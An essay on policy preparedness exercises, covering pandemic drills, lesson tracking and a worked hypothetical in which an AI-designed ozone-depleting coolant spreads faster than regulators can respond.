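1. Outsiders write several scenarios and draw one at random. Hallett recommends an external "red team" to challenge the planning. At least one scenario should involve a hazard that is on nobody's list.
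2. The exercise begins with an ambiguous first report. Cygnus started in the seventh week of its pandemic and Crimson Contagion on day 47, so neither gave officials much practice at the earliest decisions.
3. The people who would sign the orders take part themselves. Deputies may know the procedures better, which would hide a problem.
4. Whoever proposes an action has to find the clause that permits it. A lawyer playing the laboratory or company then tries to show that it does not.
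5. An observer times each step, including the wait for a signature or a test result.
6. Another observer logs every power, person or piece of information that turns out to be missing.

Officials draft the orders but do not issue them. The organisers should also simulate the public's response. According to the report on Exercise Cygnus (released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023), participants relied on "unsubstantiated assumptions" about how people would react. This may be partly because the exercise had no rolling news coverage.

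Health authorities in New Jersey, New York and the US Virgin Islands showed the value of surprise when they ran 73 unannounced drills in early 2026. Actors walked into clinics and emergency departments pretending to have symptoms of bird flu. According to CIDRAP's *Using fake avian flu patients, researchers show need for faster action*, staff checked symptoms in 93% of the drills but asked about exposure to bird flu in only 10%. They masked and isolated the patient in 60%. Among patients who were isolated, the median time to isolation was 11 minutes, close to the ten-minute target, but 29% of patients were never isolated. The programme is voluntary, as NYC Health + Hospitals notes, so facilities that did not take part may well do worse.

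The mix of experts in an exercise also matters. *Exploring integrated advice and avian influenza knowledge gaps* (Schreijer, 2026) describes two Dutch simulations in which medical experts and social scientists first wrote advice separately. The two groups disagreed about how urgent the outbreak was. When the organisers mixed them, each group noticed things the other had missed, and they argued at length about closing schools. The same method would suit an exercise about a hazard from AI-accelerated science, with chemists, lawyers and diplomats drafting advice separately before they meet.

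Organisers should decide beforehand what counts as success. New Zealand's flu exercise in 2007 had 17 objectives and 68 performance indicators, according to the *Report on Exercise Cruickshank*. For a new hazard, a few timed indicators might be enough, such as how many hours it takes for the evidence to reach someone with the authority to stop the work.

Exercises are expensive and take officials away from other work. Hallett wants a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. If research sped up tenfold, that would not be often enough, and a government would also need half-day tests every few months, each on a different hazard.

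### Checking that someone acted on the lessons

The same problems came up in British exercises from 2003 to 2016, including difficulties in tracing contacts, isolating people and finding spare hospital capacity. A simple check is therefore to count how many lessons in a new report were also in the last one. A high number means that lessons are being recorded but not acted on.

Each lesson also needs a named owner, a deadline and a test of completion that an outsider can apply. According to a government analysis released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the Cygnus lessons informed the later work programme but "do not match one-for-one". This makes individual lessons hard to trace. A lesson such as "improve access to information" can stay in progress forever, whereas a second exercise can test whether "the regulator can obtain a gas's formula within five days". Someone other than the owner should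 decide when a lesson is closed.

Publishing exercise reports also helps. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) came out four years after the exercise. The body that represents English councils saw it only after someone else's lawsuit, and did not hear of Exercise Alice until 2022. Hallett recommends a public report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six. The UK Government (2025) now publishes updates on individual inquiry recommendations.

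Britain's latest exercise, Pegasus, is a partial improvement. It took place in autumn 2025, involved every government department, and used an invented enterovirus instead of flu, as Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025) records. Live play ended on November 5, so Hallett's deadline would have fallen in early February. Officials put some early findings into the UK Government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) in March, but the strategy schedules the full report for winter 2026. Urgent lessons should not wait for a long exercise to finish, though ministers can reply that Pegasus was still incomplete in February. Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025* gives summer 2026 as the planned date for its last phase, on recovery.

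One of those findings was that decision-making roles were unclear, especially for local bodies. The UK Government (2026) also plans to replace the draft flu bill on which the Coronavirus Act was based. The new draft, due by March 2027, will have modules that ministers can select according to how a disease spreads, and the government intends to consult Parliament about it between pandemics. An exercise could test the draft against a disease its writers had not considered.

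### An invented gas

Suppose an AI system designs a gas that cools computer chips better than anything on the market. Nobody realises that it also destroys ozone. Factories make 1,000 tonnes a year when the clock starts, and output doubles every nine months, so after t months it is

output = 1,000 × 2^(t/9) tonnes a year

A government could use this as an exercise. The log from the first day might look like this, in a country that has made no special preparations:

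| Time | What an official tries | What the law allows | Missing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:40 | Asks the maker for the formula | The maker may keep it secret | To demand it in confidence |
| 2:15 | Orders a test for ozone damage | The agency may test only listed chemicals | To test any gas made in large amounts |
| 3:30 | Asks other states to freeze output | The Montreal Protocol's quick procedure covers only listed chemicals | A treaty rule based on effect |
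| 5:10 | Tries to freeze output at home | The minister must first consult for 90 days | A temporary freeze during consultation |

Suppose the government and its treaty partners fill these gaps. A permanent assessor collects reports on any new gas whose output passes 1,000 tonnes a year. A rule covers every gas that does more than a set amount of damage to ozone per tonne, whatever its formula. Output is frozen automatically once the assessor confirms the damage.

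| Step | Unprepared | Prepared | Why it is faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 18 months | 4 months | Makers report, so nobody has to find the gas in air samples |
| Assessment | 10 months | 3 months | The assessor already has staff and a laboratory |
| Negotiation | 14 months | 1 month | States have agreed the rule and only confirm the finding |
| Rulemaking | 12 months | 2 months | Each country has already passed the law |
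| Total | 54 months | 10 months | |

Output doubles six times in 54 months, reaching 64,000 tonnes a year. In ten months it reaches about 2,200. Ozone loss depends on the total released, which is about 68,000 tonnes in the first case and 1,300 in the second if all the gas eventually escapes. The freeze is also easier to impose at 2,200 tonnes a year, when a few factories are involved and customers can still go back to their old coolant.

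The unprepared timetable is not especially pessimistic. It allows 26 months for negotiation and rulemaking, and novichoks were added to the chemical weapons lists 27 months after the poisoning that prompted the change. Still, all eight durations are guesses, and timing real officials would be an easy way to improve several of them.

### Which step matters most

Output grows by about 8% a month, so saving a month has the same proportional effect at any step. The most valuable preparation is therefore whichever saves the most months. In the table, only one step changes at a time.

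| Step | Growth if only this step is prepared | Growth if only this step is unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 22-fold | 6.3-fold |
| Assessment | 37-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Negotiation | 24-fold | 5.9-fold |
| Rulemaking | 30-fold | 4.7-fold |

Detection ranks first, narrowly ahead of negotiation. No single step is enough. Output would still grow 13-fold with only the standing assessor, which speeds up detection and assessment, and 11-fold with only the rule and trigger.

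Detection is also the step that could go most badly wrong. If the maker hid its output and nobody noticed the gas for three years, even a government that had prepared everything else would take 42 months, and output would grow 25-fold. An objection from one state would matter less. If it added eight months, as Russia's did with novichoks, the total would be 18 months and output would grow fourfold.

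The speed of growth changes how much preparation is worth:

| Output doubles every | Unprepared, 54 months | Prepared, 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 8-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 9 months | 64-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 6 months | 512-fold | 3.2-fold |

The formula allows output to grow 512-fold, but actual growth also depends on demand. Suppose demand for the gas stops growing at 20,000 tonnes a year. If output doubled every nine months, it would reach that level after 39 months. Better detection alone would bring the rule into force at month 40, when output had already peaked. The rule would still prevent about 23,000 tonnes of production over the following 14 months, but the factories would already be built and their owners would have a strong reason to oppose it.
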